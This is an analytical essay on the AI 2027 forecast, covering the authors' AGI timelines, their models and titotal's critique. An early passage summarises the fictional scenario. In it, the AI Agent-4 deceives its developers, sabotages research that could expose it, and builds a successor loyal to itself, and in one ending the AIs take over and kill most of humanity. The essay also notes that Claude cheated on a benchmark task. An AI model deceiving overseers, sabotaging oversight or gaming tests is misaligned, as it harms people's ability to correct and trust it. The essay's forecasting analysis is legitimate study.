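The scenario's pace depends on the assumption that each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take if people did the research alone, with no increase in the computing power used for training. Their central estimates were about 4 years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher (unless the first superhuman coder already qualifies as one), 19 years for the next step, and 95 for the last. With the assumed speedup, the scenario fits all three steps into nine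 months. If the speedup is much weaker than they assumed, coding could be fully automated in March 2027 and superintelligence could still be decades away.

### The vote and the two endings

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. Its training rewarded success at tasks and did not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. In September the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that might expose it. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. DeepCent is only two months behind, partly because of the stolen model, so stopping could give China the lead. The story splits at the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4.

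In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and by the end of 2027 Agent-5 is advising most of the powerful people in Washington. Robot factories spread in 2028. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that is secretly a deal between the two AIs, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

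In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, proves that Agent-4 has been lying, shuts it down, and builds a weaker system that reasons in plain English that people can check. The President merges rival companies' computing power into OpenBrain to protect its lead. OpenBrain's later systems are aligned, the United States and China make a deal, and humanity survives. A small committee of executives and officials controls the AI. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later because of the slowdown.

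The team wrote the race ending first because they thought it more plausible. Lifland told AXRP that they added the other ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them appear too confident. They had tried to write a version in which the world slows down for much longer, but could not find a path through international politics that seemed realistic. The hopeful ending therefore relies on luck, since its researchers have a few months to solve alignment and cannot be sure they have succeeded.

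### What the authors believed in April 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland have the fullest records of AGI forecasts. AI Futures Project later compiled their median estimates of when AGI would arrive, inferring some of the early medians from other forecasts they had made.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
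| January 2024, as drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |

When Lifland drafted a story about AGI in 2027, his own median forecast was 2038, eleven years later than Kokotajlo's. By publication the gap had shrunk to three years, and the same research had moved both forecasts. Lifland moved his earlier partly because early versions of the team's timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected, and partly because AI systems did better than he had guessed on a set of AI research engineering tasks. Kokotajlo moved his later in February 2025, crediting an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He added that he was probably receptive to it because progress from larger training runs had seemed to slow.

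Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so he gave AGI less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland reached 2031 by adding a year to his 2030 median for a superhuman coder (SC).

The other authors left less precise records. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he and the rest of the team had medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s" and expected automation to go more slowly than Kokotajlo did. He included Larsen and Dean in that range but didn't give a year for either. The team agreed more on the single most likely year. Lifland recalled on AXRP that practically everyone put it at or close to 2027.

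### Why the story stayed in 2027

The scenario used 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast when drafting began. The intuition, as Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast, was that AI systems already seemed very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so the main job left was to train them for those. If that was the only big obstacle, three years could well be enough.

By the time Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, the team had nearly finished the story. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that they left it alone because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and "it would be annoying to change". Lifland later confirmed the second reason on the AXRP podcast. He said it would have been a lot of work to move the events to 2028 or 2029, or to make progress after the superhuman coder twice as fast or half as fast, although the computing figures were fairly easy to adjust.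 Some of the plot is also tied to the calendar, since the slowdown ending follows the 2028 American presidential campaign from the primaries to the vote.

The first reason makes sense, since a story has to happen in some year and the most likely one is a natural choice. But it applies better to Kokotajlo than to his co-authors. Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as what "an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", meaning faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team thought possible. The most likely year can be that early if the forecast has a long enough tail of later years.

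The 80th percentile is probably too cautious a description of Kokotajlo's own view of when AGI will arrive, given his median of 2028. It better fits the team's overall view and the scenario as a whole. Even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the takeoff forecast gives superintelligence less than an even chance of arriving by that December, so the whole scenario is less likely than its first big milestone.

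### Where readers met the hedges

The authors expressed plenty of doubt in April 2025, but they scattered it. Roughly in the order in which a reader would have come across it:

- **The introduction.** On the website, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their "best guess" but also "one of many possible futures". In explaining why the exercise is valuable, they add that they have set themselves "an impossible task", like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. The PDF has a different introduction, which admits that "much of this is guesswork" and describes superintelligence by the end of the decade, with no mention of 2027, as "strikingly plausible".
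- **The end of 2026.** An optional note explains that the forecast is much better grounded up to this point than after it, because AI begins to speed up its own development in 2027 and trends become a poor guide.
- **March 2027.** A note on SC admits to high uncertainty about how long a task an AI must handle before it qualifies. It also states that every forecaster placed 2027 among the most likely years for SC.
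- **September and October 2027.** One note acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the speed of progress after SC. Another compares predicting the strategy of superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and says that the authors are "not particularly attached" to this scenario.
- **The end of the slowdown branch.** A last note reminds readers that the scenario is a forecast and that the authors do not endorse many of the choices in it. This concerns what people ought to do, and has no bearing on the date.
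- **Other pages.** The supplements contain the probability distributions. AI Futures Project's page about the team calls April 2027 the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

On the website, the notes inside the story are in boxes that readers have to open, and in the PDF they are appendices. Someone who read straight through would have seen the doubts in the introduction and then a confident narrative, with each chapter headed by a month. In both versions, the main text of the introduction gave no author's median, and the team added a note about medians to the website only in November 2025. Alexander's blog post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", was much plainer and gave Kokotajlo's median and the 80th-percentile description in a single paragraph.

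One hedge, in the note at the end of 2026, could even mislead, because it describes AI's climb past all humans over the course of 2027 as "roughly our median guess". The next clause makes clear that the authors meant how long the climb would take, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that their median for AGI was 2027.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that a lot of people seemed not to know the supplements existed, though he thought they turned a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research.

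## Did the AI 2027 timelines models support the date?

The AI 2027 timelines models supported the date, but only weakly. The timelines supplement contains two models of when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic ran both with their own estimates, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch ran one of them with theirs. Every run put 2027 among the most likely years for SC. However, the inputs that mattered most were judgements with little data behind them, and a coding error made the predicted arrival of SC about nine months too early.

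| April 2025 forecast for SC | Lifland: median (80% interval) | Jurkovic: median (80% interval) | FutureSearch: median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
| Gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

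### Extending the time horizon

The time-horizon model, which the supplement calls "time horizon extension", combines METR's trend with a guess at how long a horizon SC needs. It has these main inputs, where a month means 160 hours of work and a year means 2,000:

| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | fixed |
| Horizon needed for SC, Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
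| Horizon needed for SC, Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Companies' lead over their own public models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The doubling time is a compromise between different estimates. METR's data gave 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024, though the 3.5-month figure came from only a few models. Another coding benchmark gave 2.5 months.

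The two forecasters disagreed much more about the time horizon required for SC. Lifland thought that an AI able to do projects that take the best engineers six months could probably automate large coding projects. He then raised the requirement to ten years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were often new to the code. On problems in METR's own software, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as those who knew the code. Jurkovic considered ten years a sensible upper bound. Lifland told AXRP that people "disagree wildly" about this input, and he considered it one of the approach's two biggest limitations.

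The simulation calculates how many months of progress at the 2024 rate would bring the horizon to the required length, and adds the months for speed and cost. It then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up AI research, and subtracts the companies' internal lead.

Lifland thought the other big limitation was the shape of the growth curve. He gave 45% each to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Lifland told AXRP that he had thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he saw little empirical support for it and knew others disagreed, so he weighted the two about equally.

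### The mathematics of shrinking doublings

If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

T(n) = D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

0.9ⁿ stays above zero for every n, so T never reaches 10D. With D at 4.5 months, the horizon passes every finite length within 45 months. The simulation starts in April 2025, so the horizon becomes infinite at the beginning of 2029, even without any speed-up from AI doing research.

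The number of doublings between two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Going from 15 minutes to one month is a 640-fold increase, or about 9.3 doublings.

| Growth in the 80% horizon | Doublings | Months at a constant rate | Months if each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1 month | 9.3 | 42 | 28 |
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
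| 15 minutes to 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| 15 seconds to 1 month | 15.2 | 69 | 36 |

Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but on the superexponential curve it takes only eight months longer to reach. That helps explain why they both got a median of 2027 despite disagreeing so much about what SC requires. Raising the threshold another 120-fold, to 1,200 years, adds four months.

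The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Reaching ten years takes 37 months under that assumption, but it would take 51 months if the reduction were 5% and 28 months if it were 15%. The April version used 10% in every superexponential run, so its published intervals left out one of the largest uncertainties in the model.

### From a benchmark to real work

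The other model, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, METR's collection of research-engineering problems, such as making a program for training AI run faster. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 with a method that keeps the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems, leaving out one that AI could solve by luck and one on which Claude reliably cheated. They estimated that the best human would average about 1.5. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to past AI scores, assuming that scores would level off at around 2.0. The curve predicted that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026.

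An AI that matches the best human on RE-Bench would still lack much of what an engineer at an AI company needs. The forecasters listed these gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

| Gap | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
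| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirtyfold speed and numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months, Jurkovic's to 32.6 and FutureSearch's to 74.6. The simulation draws a value for each gap and again shortens the total as AI speeds up research. It also halves the growth in computing power from 2029 to allow for limits on companies' spending.

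Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged having reasonable data only for the gaps in time horizon and in speed and cost. For vague goals, Lifland guessed that removing automatic feedback would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied that by 2 to 10 because harder tasks have even less feedback, and then by 10% to 50% because AI would already have closed much of the gap by then. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine the ranges, and he thought the result, 0.8 to 45 months, seemed about right.

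*Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at listing such gaps in advance and discover more once AI has closed the first set. The reply there was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from a superhuman coder (SC). The row for anything missed still deserves more attention than it got, because FutureSearch's estimate is nearly three times Lifland's and neither is based on data.

### titotal's critique

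In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models", which focused on the time-horizon model and its superexponential curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered in a comment at the time, and the AI Futures Project published a full reply late that year, "Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model".

titotal noticed that the curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. In the table above, starting 60 times lower, at 15 seconds, adds only eight months to the time needed to reach one month. If AI in 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, it would still reach Lifland's ten-year threshold within 45 months. A forecast that hardly depends on what AI can do today looks suspicious.

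AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the initial doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, a less capable AI should start with slower ones. If the doubling from 15 minutes takes 4.5 months and each earlier doubling took longer by the same rule, getting from 15 seconds to 15 minutes would take about 39 months, so the starting point matters a great deal.

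This is a good answer about the starting point, but it doesn't address the threshold. The predicted time until SC still depends mostly on the current doubling time and the 10%, and hardly at all on whether SC needs a horizon of ten years or a thousand.

### Was there a good reason for the curve?

titotal also argued that the supplement gave little justification for this particular curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed to the faster trend since 2024 and to an intuition that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one day to two.

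Lifland and Jurkovic also argued in a footnote that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, and that allowing for this would make growth look more superexponential. titotal objected that it would make growth look less superexponential. If companies took longer to release older models, those models' abilities existed earlier than METR's graph shows, so progress since then has been slower than it looks. Lifland and Jurkovic now say their argument was mistaken.

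AI Futures Project conceded that its thinking had been "underdeveloped" but concluded that it should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance. It mainly argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because the horizon compares AI with people. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. METR's researchers made the same point when they introduced the measure. The April supplement had expressed more doubt, noting that an AI could beat people at long tasks and still fail most of them, which would leave its horizon finite.

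The reply's test case for this is engineers who work at 100 times normal speed. Even if an ordinary engineer had only a 2% chance of finishing an enormous task in the time allowed, 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of at least one success. That exceeds the 80% the model requires, provided the engineers can recognise a success.

The second argument is that very short tasks depend on many kinds of specialised knowledge, while very long ones depend on a few general abilities, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can finish a thousand-year project should therefore need little extra ability to finish a two-thousand-year one.

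Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that doubling times had begun to shrink in 2025, when horizons were 15 minutes, or that they shrink by 10%. Lifland tried to check the 10% figure by estimating how hard various jumps in horizon are before working out what his estimates implied. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. He concluded that the model's curve bends too much at short horizons relative to long ones, and said his own coding experience suggested the bend would become substantial somewhere between weeks and months.

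The date depends on when the doublings start to speed up. Suppose horizons double every 4.5 months until they reach a week, the next doubling also takes 4.5 months, and each one after that takes 30% less time than the one before. The ten-year threshold then arrives after 47 months, compared with 37 in the model. That is still more than two years sooner than at a constant rate.

METR's data could not show which forecast was right. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to the same past results, each with three adjustable numbers, and they fit almost equally well. One curve reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other is at a few months. AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence. It relied on the conceptual arguments instead.

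Some later evidence favours the curve for software tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI has already entered the period of shrinking doubling times on these tasks, because it can keep finding and fixing its mistakes. But SC also has to handle work that is hard to check, where the article says AI is limited by poor judgement.

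### What the code and the graph got wrong

The clearest error titotal found was in how the code handled AI's contribution to research. The model starts with AI making algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast as in 2024, and Lifland's median for the speed-up at the superhuman coder (SC) milestone was 8.5. The code increased the multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 by a constant factor at each step, so halfway along it was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant only the part above 1 to grow this way, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. titotal caught the problem by running the model backwards, which gave multipliers below 1 for past years, implying that AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

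Because algorithms account for only half of progress in the model, the error made overall progress at the halfway point 2.0 times the 2024 rate instead of 1.4. On the constant-rate curve, Lifland's median inputs require 77 months of progress, including four for speed and cost, which by this formula take about 40 calendar months with the error and 50 without it. On the superexponential curve, they require 41 months of progress, which take about 21 calendar months with the error and 27 without it. AI Futures Project found that correcting the error alone would delay the model's median by nine months.

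The same arithmetic supports another of titotal's complaints, that the "exponential" case isn't exponential in calendar time, because the speed-up from AI research bends that curve upward too. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* had no note about this with its three growth cases when it was first published, but the team later added one.

titotal also found a gap between the description and the code in the gaps model. The S-shaped curve through the RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation. Each forecaster typed in a range of dates instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, far wider than the curve implied. (titotal at first wrote that the supplement had left this input out altogether, and retracted that after the team pointed to it.) The team denied misrepresenting the code but agreed that the text was unclear. It also basically agreed that the RE-Bench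 step served no purpose, and left it out of the model that replaced this one in December 2025.

A note in the scenario includes a graph of METR's results with a curve rising steeply towards March 2027. Lifland had drawn it separately as a simplified illustration, but readers could easily take it for the model's output. In the caption, each doubling took 15% less time than the last, whereas the model used 10%, and the graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Much later, the team discovered that the code behind the curve had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon rather than the horizon itself. Lifland had planned to replace the graph with a real run of the model but ran out of time.

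Alexander and Kokotajlo had cited new AI models that landed on the curve as evidence for the forecast, although Kokotajlo said it was "way too early to call". AI Futures Project apologised for the graph but argued that the mistake had weakened its own case. The drawn curve ran above the timelines model's typical path in 2025, so the new results would have looked even better against the real forecast. That argument holds for the speed of progress, but a few months of data cannot show whether later doublings will take less time, and the team accepted that the results were mostly evidence about speed.

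### What remained after the corrections

The team had offered bounties for criticism and paid $500 to titotal and another $500 to Peter Johnson, whose suggestions led to a revised model in May 2025. The biggest revision accounted better for diminishing returns in software research, and moved the time-horizon median 13 months later. Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement records how Lifland's results changed:

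| Lifland's model | Median for SC, April 2025 | Median for SC, May 2025 | Modal year, April 2025 | Modal year, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | August 2027 | February 2029 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Gaps model | December 2028 | March 2030 | 2027 | 2027 and 2028 about equal |

The April time-horizon model's forecast peaked a year before the scenario's date. After the May changes and the correction of the coding error, its median became November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

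AI Futures Project defended its core conclusion by pointing to that 30%, which it said still made SC by 2027 a serious possibility. It argued that people who have to plan careers or policies need some estimate of when AGI will come, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. In effect, titotal had already answered this argument by refusing to offer a rival forecast. titotal wrote that nobody should base life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor a good fit to data behind it, and that people would do better to choose plans that can survive being wrong about AI.

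The two positions are closer than they sound, because a 30% chance is a reason to prepare for more than one outcome. But the 30% depends on the disputed curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal by someone who had also experimented with the code, describes setting the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero because the curve looked suspect. Lifland estimated that someone who did this but accepted the rest of the model would still get more than a 10% chance of SC by the end of 2027. The models therefore made 2027 hard to dismiss, but they could not establish it as the most likely year without an assumption that the evidence didn't settle.

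In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer to the supplement stating that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The disclaimer would have helped readers if it had appeared next to the graphs in April.

### Why Lifland's own date was 2030

Lifland trusted the gaps model considerably more than the time-horizon model, because he preferred to estimate the missing skills directly rather than account for them with one very long horizon. His starting point was therefore closer to December 2028 than to August 2027. He suspected that both models contained mistakes, and he thought that whatever they left out was more likely to delay SC than to hasten it. He did see one reason outside the models to take 2027 seriously, which was that many researchers at AI companies expected AGI by then.

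FutureSearch also added about a year to its model's result, and in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* it gave examples of possible problems that neither model included: governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, a leading company might stumble, or the companies might not make SC their top priority.

Lifland was right to be cautious about his own models. By the end of 2025, the corrections had brought the time-horizon model's median to within a few months of the 2030 date he had reached largely by judgement.

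## How and why did the authors' dates move between April 2025 and August 2026?

In the nine months after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI about two and a half years later, and Lifland moved his three and a half years later. Both then moved their dates earlier, and by August 2026 Kokotajlo's median was back in 2028, the year he had given at publication. The initial delay came more from corrections to the forecasting model than from anything that happened in AI. A major reason for the later reversal was that coding agents improved faster than either forecaster had expected.

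### The medians and the reasons for them

The AI Futures Project has recorded the two forecasters' medians, along with any reasons they had noted or could remember. AGI here means TED-AI, although some of the early forecasts were about similar events under other names.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Basis or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 |
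| Early 2020 | about 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | An even chance of passing a "point of no return" by then |
| August 2021 | 2029 | |
| December 2022 | 2027 | He had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose view he broadly shared |
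| November 2025 | 2030 | Events were running somewhat slower than the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | The AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | Faster progress in AI coding |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | New forecasting methods that agreed with each other |

| Date | Lifland's median | Basis or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He discounted early dates because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI |
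| July 2022 | 2050 | AI did much better than he had predicted on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4, though he no longer remembers exactly |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly the time he spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the first timelines model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | His forecast for a superhuman coder, plus a year |
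| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The finished model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI coding |

The April 2026 entries are the previous medians minus a year and a half, because the AI Futures Project said both had moved earlier by that much. Kokotajlo's August figure comes from a reader who quoted it in a comment on the AI Futures Project's post that month.

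Some of the early jumps partly reflect a change in what was being forecast. Kokotajlo's twenty-year drop during 2020 probably overstates how much he changed his mind, because a "point of no return" is a different event from human-level machine intelligence. Still, the revisions of 2025 and 2026 are small compared with the earlier ones. Lifland's median fell by 22 years between 2021 and January 2024, before the group had a timelines model, and one of his later reasons was the influence of the people he spent time with.

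Scott Alexander gave fuller numbers in June 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a lower bar than TED-AI, and separately counts the years employers would need to adopt it. He sides with Lifland over Kokotajlo, partly because he can't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow down algorithms. He says he hasn't changed his mind since *AI 2027*, though 2034 is a little later than the "early 2030s" he had mentioned then.

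It is unclear whether Alexander's "by 2027" includes 2027 itself. If it does, he gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the eighteen months or so after he wrote and another 25% chance of arriving in the following seven years. That would normally make 2027 his most likely single year, but his "modal scenario" has AGI in 2031. He seems to have used that phrase to mean a typical course of events.

### How the AI Futures Model works

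The model that the AI Futures Project released at the end of December 2025 simulates a leading AI company's progress from today's coding assistants to superintelligence in one continuous run. The company uses human researchers, AI labour and computing power for experiments to improve its software. Better software and bigger training runs raise effective compute, the combined measure that Aschenbrenner also used, and higher effective compute makes the AI more useful in the next round of research. The team divides the simulation into three stages.

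The first stage is automating coding, which ends with an automated coder (AC). The forecaster guesses how long a time horizon an AC would need, and the model extends METR's trend to find how much effective compute would produce it. The trend bends down if companies run short of chips, investment, energy or recruits, and up if AI speeds up research or if longer horizons get easier to double. Once the company has its AC, the horizon keeps growing but no longer affects the results.

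In the next stage, AI acquires research taste. An AC lets the company build experiments faster, but someone still has to choose them, and the company has limited computing power to run them. The time it takes to reach a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is when the AC arrives, and how much that taste improves with further progress.

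The last stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI does all the research. Ideas get harder to find as the company uses up the easy ones, while the AI gets better at finding them. The team summarises this contest in a ratio, b. Suppose that research taste is the only thing improving, and measure how long AI takes to double the speed of software research. Then b is the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. If the first takes D months, n doublings take

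T(n) = D(1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b).

The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* had a b of roughly 0.7. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take 19 months. With the new model's median b of about 1.2, they would take 13 years. Takeoff is faster than that in the full simulation, because computing power keeps growing and coding keeps improving, but the difference shows how much takeoff speed depends on this one ratio. The forecaster is very uncertain about b. It is below 1 in 38% of the simulations, which means that doublings get faster, and below 0.7 in 17%.

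Early dates and fast takeoffs also tend to go together in the model. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in 2027, 35% have a ratio more aggressive than the old model's. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link was right. He thought a later arrival might bring an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have so much computing power by then.

The team admits that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It also calls the step from skill at AI research to general ability "very rough". The AGI medians in the two tables depend on that step, so they are less reliable than the coding forecasts.

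### Where the extra years came from

With every input set to Lifland's median, the new model gives December 2031 for SC. The old time-horizon model gave January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the growth curve, hence the group's "3-5 year" shift. The five-year comparison is fairer because it uses the old model's faster curve, and the new model's median case is also faster than exponential.

| Change from the April 2025 model | Delay to SC | What kind of change it was |
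|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before SC arrives | about 2 years | Corrected modelling |
| New estimates for inputs, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year | Partly new evidence |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | about 1 year | A revised projection |
| Experiments need computing power as well as people | about 1 year | Added to the model |

The April model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. Economists often model efficiency, S, as growing at a rate proportional to R/S^β, where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Doubling R speeds up growth at first, but if β is above zero, the faster rise in S then pulls the growth rate back down, so R has to keep increasing to maintain the pace. Lifland and his colleagues hadn't realised that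 their model in effect set β to zero.

The old model also overestimated how much half-capable AI would help. Half of the overestimate came from the coding error titotal had found, and the other half from a choice the team now considers optimistic. Some of the reasons for the two-year delay were therefore already known by December, because the group had revised the old model for diminishing returns in May and titotal had reported the coding error in June.

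New measurements of AI account for only about 0.6 of the five years. The 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the old inputs predicted. Even this reading of the evidence is one-sided, as the team acknowledged, because it ignores the 50% horizon, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had just done well. The corrections and the added limit on experiments did not depend on new information about AI, so the authors could in principle have made them before they published the scenario.

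Each forecaster then adjusted the model's results. Lifland moved AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 because he suspected undiscovered mistakes and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. He moved TED-AI about a year and a half earlier because the model leaves out what AI could do for chip design, manufacturing and the wider economy.

Kokotajlo's intuition conflicted with the model. He still expected more or less the events of *AI 2027*, a year or two late, and found it hard to believe that AC was more than five years away. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and kept the model's median, but widened the range on both sides. When he tried an exponential time-horizon trend with his other inputs unchanged, the model's date for AC moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential version gave 2030.

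### The turn back in April 2026

In December, Kokotajlo had listed evidence that would change his mind. He would move his dates earlier if time horizons kept growing at their recent pace, or if AI revenue grew fourfold or more during 2026. Revenue growth of twofold or less would count as evidence for later dates. He expected the benchmark trends to slow within a year or two. He thought they had sped up since 2024 because companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and that companies couldn't keep expanding it that fast once it took up most of their training compute.

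The slowdown hadn't come by April. METR had revised its set of tasks, and the trend was steeper on the new version. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all continued it. The AI Futures Project also pointed to sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion nine months after release. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

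A simplified calculation estimates the effect of each of Kokotajlo's two revisions. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and grows exponentially, and count a year as 2,000 working hours. Reaching three years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another 6 months. About three-quarters of the total reduction comes from the shorter doubling time, which can be checked against METR's data, and the rest comes from a judgement about what an AC needs. The real model departs from this exponential trend and gave a smaller shift, but it too relies on one input that can be checked against data and one that is a judgement. The revisions may also count one surprise twice, since Opus 4.6 helped to shorten the doubling time and was a reason Kokotajlo lowered the requirement.

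Lifland's AC median moved from early 2032 (mid-2032 in the December post) to mid-2030. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, he attributed most of his remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo about AC to a "pure vibes-level difference" over how far coding agents still had to go. Kokotajlo also argued that an AC needs to handle only tasks long enough to start a feedback loop, after which its horizon would lengthen faster than the tasks it had to do. Lifland said he didn't fully understand that argument. Their biggest disagreement about takeoff speed is over how fast research taste improves with effective compute, for which Kokotajlo's median was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1.

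### Forecasts from coding speed-up and revenue

Kokotajlo had complained in December about relying so heavily on the time horizon. Nobody knew whether an AC needed a horizon of a month or a century, and METR's tasks were getting so expensive to build that he feared METR would stop measuring horizons by 2027. He wanted to extrapolate coding uplift instead, but the data didn't exist yet. Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

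In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave uplift more weight than the time horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and added company revenue as another way to estimate how capable an AC must be. Brendan Halstead published his own forecast with the group for the first time.

Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. (An uplift of one means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves the part AI contributes.) If u is today's uplift, d the doubling time and U the uplift at AC, the wait is

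t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

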